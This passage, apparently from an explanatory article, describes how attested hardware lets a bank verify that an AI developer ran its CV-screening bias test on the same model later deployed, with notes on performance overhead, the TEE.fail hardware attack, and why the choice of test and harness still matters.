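Attested hardware is an option that takes fewer resources. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and can then sign a statement about what they ran.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the public key that goes with it.
2. The developer loads the test program and the weights into the sealed area. The hardware and the program calculate a hash, or fingerprint, of everything they load.
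3. The bank sends its test CVs in encrypted form, together with a new random number. Only the program in the sealed area can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test. The chip signs a statement that contains the fingerprints, the random number and the result.
5. The bank checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate. The random number shows that the developer hasn't reused an old statement.

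When the bank later scores real applicants, the chip can sign a new statement at the start of each session. If the fingerprint of the weights matches the one from the test, the bank is using the model it tested. Because the developer never sees the test CVs, the bank can use them again after the next update. Someone still has to inspect the program, since a fingerprint doesn't show whether the program does what the developer says.

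Running a model in a sealed area slows it only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 chip. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a prototype they built that runs standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in a sealed area.

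Attestation's weak point is the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so most criminals couldn't use it against the bank, but a dishonest developer that owns its servers could. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than secure hardware. The bank could use attestation every day and ask for a few full proofs when more was at stake, at least for smaller models.

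### Choosing the test

Both techniques prove that the developer ran the test, but not that the test was good. If the bank only swaps the names on its CVs, a flawless proof will confirm the scores, but the test will still miss a bias based on cues such as colleges, as in the hiring study.

Test results also depend on the set-up around the model. OpenAI notes that the harness, the software that runs a model during a test, can materially change the result, and gives GPT-5.5's performance on hacking exercises as an example. A developer could honestly prove that a model scored low for dangerous abilities after testing it without the tools it needed. Similarly, a CV-screening test might use short, tidy CVs when real ones are long and badly scanned.

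So the bank still needs people who know what to test. Its recruiters know what real CVs look like. An assessor inside the developer may know that a recent update included thousands of examples about job applicants, or that an internal test found something odd. The assessor could suggest a test without revealing the confidential reason for it. The developer could then commit to its weights, run the test and prove the result, and the bank could check in each session that it was using the same model.
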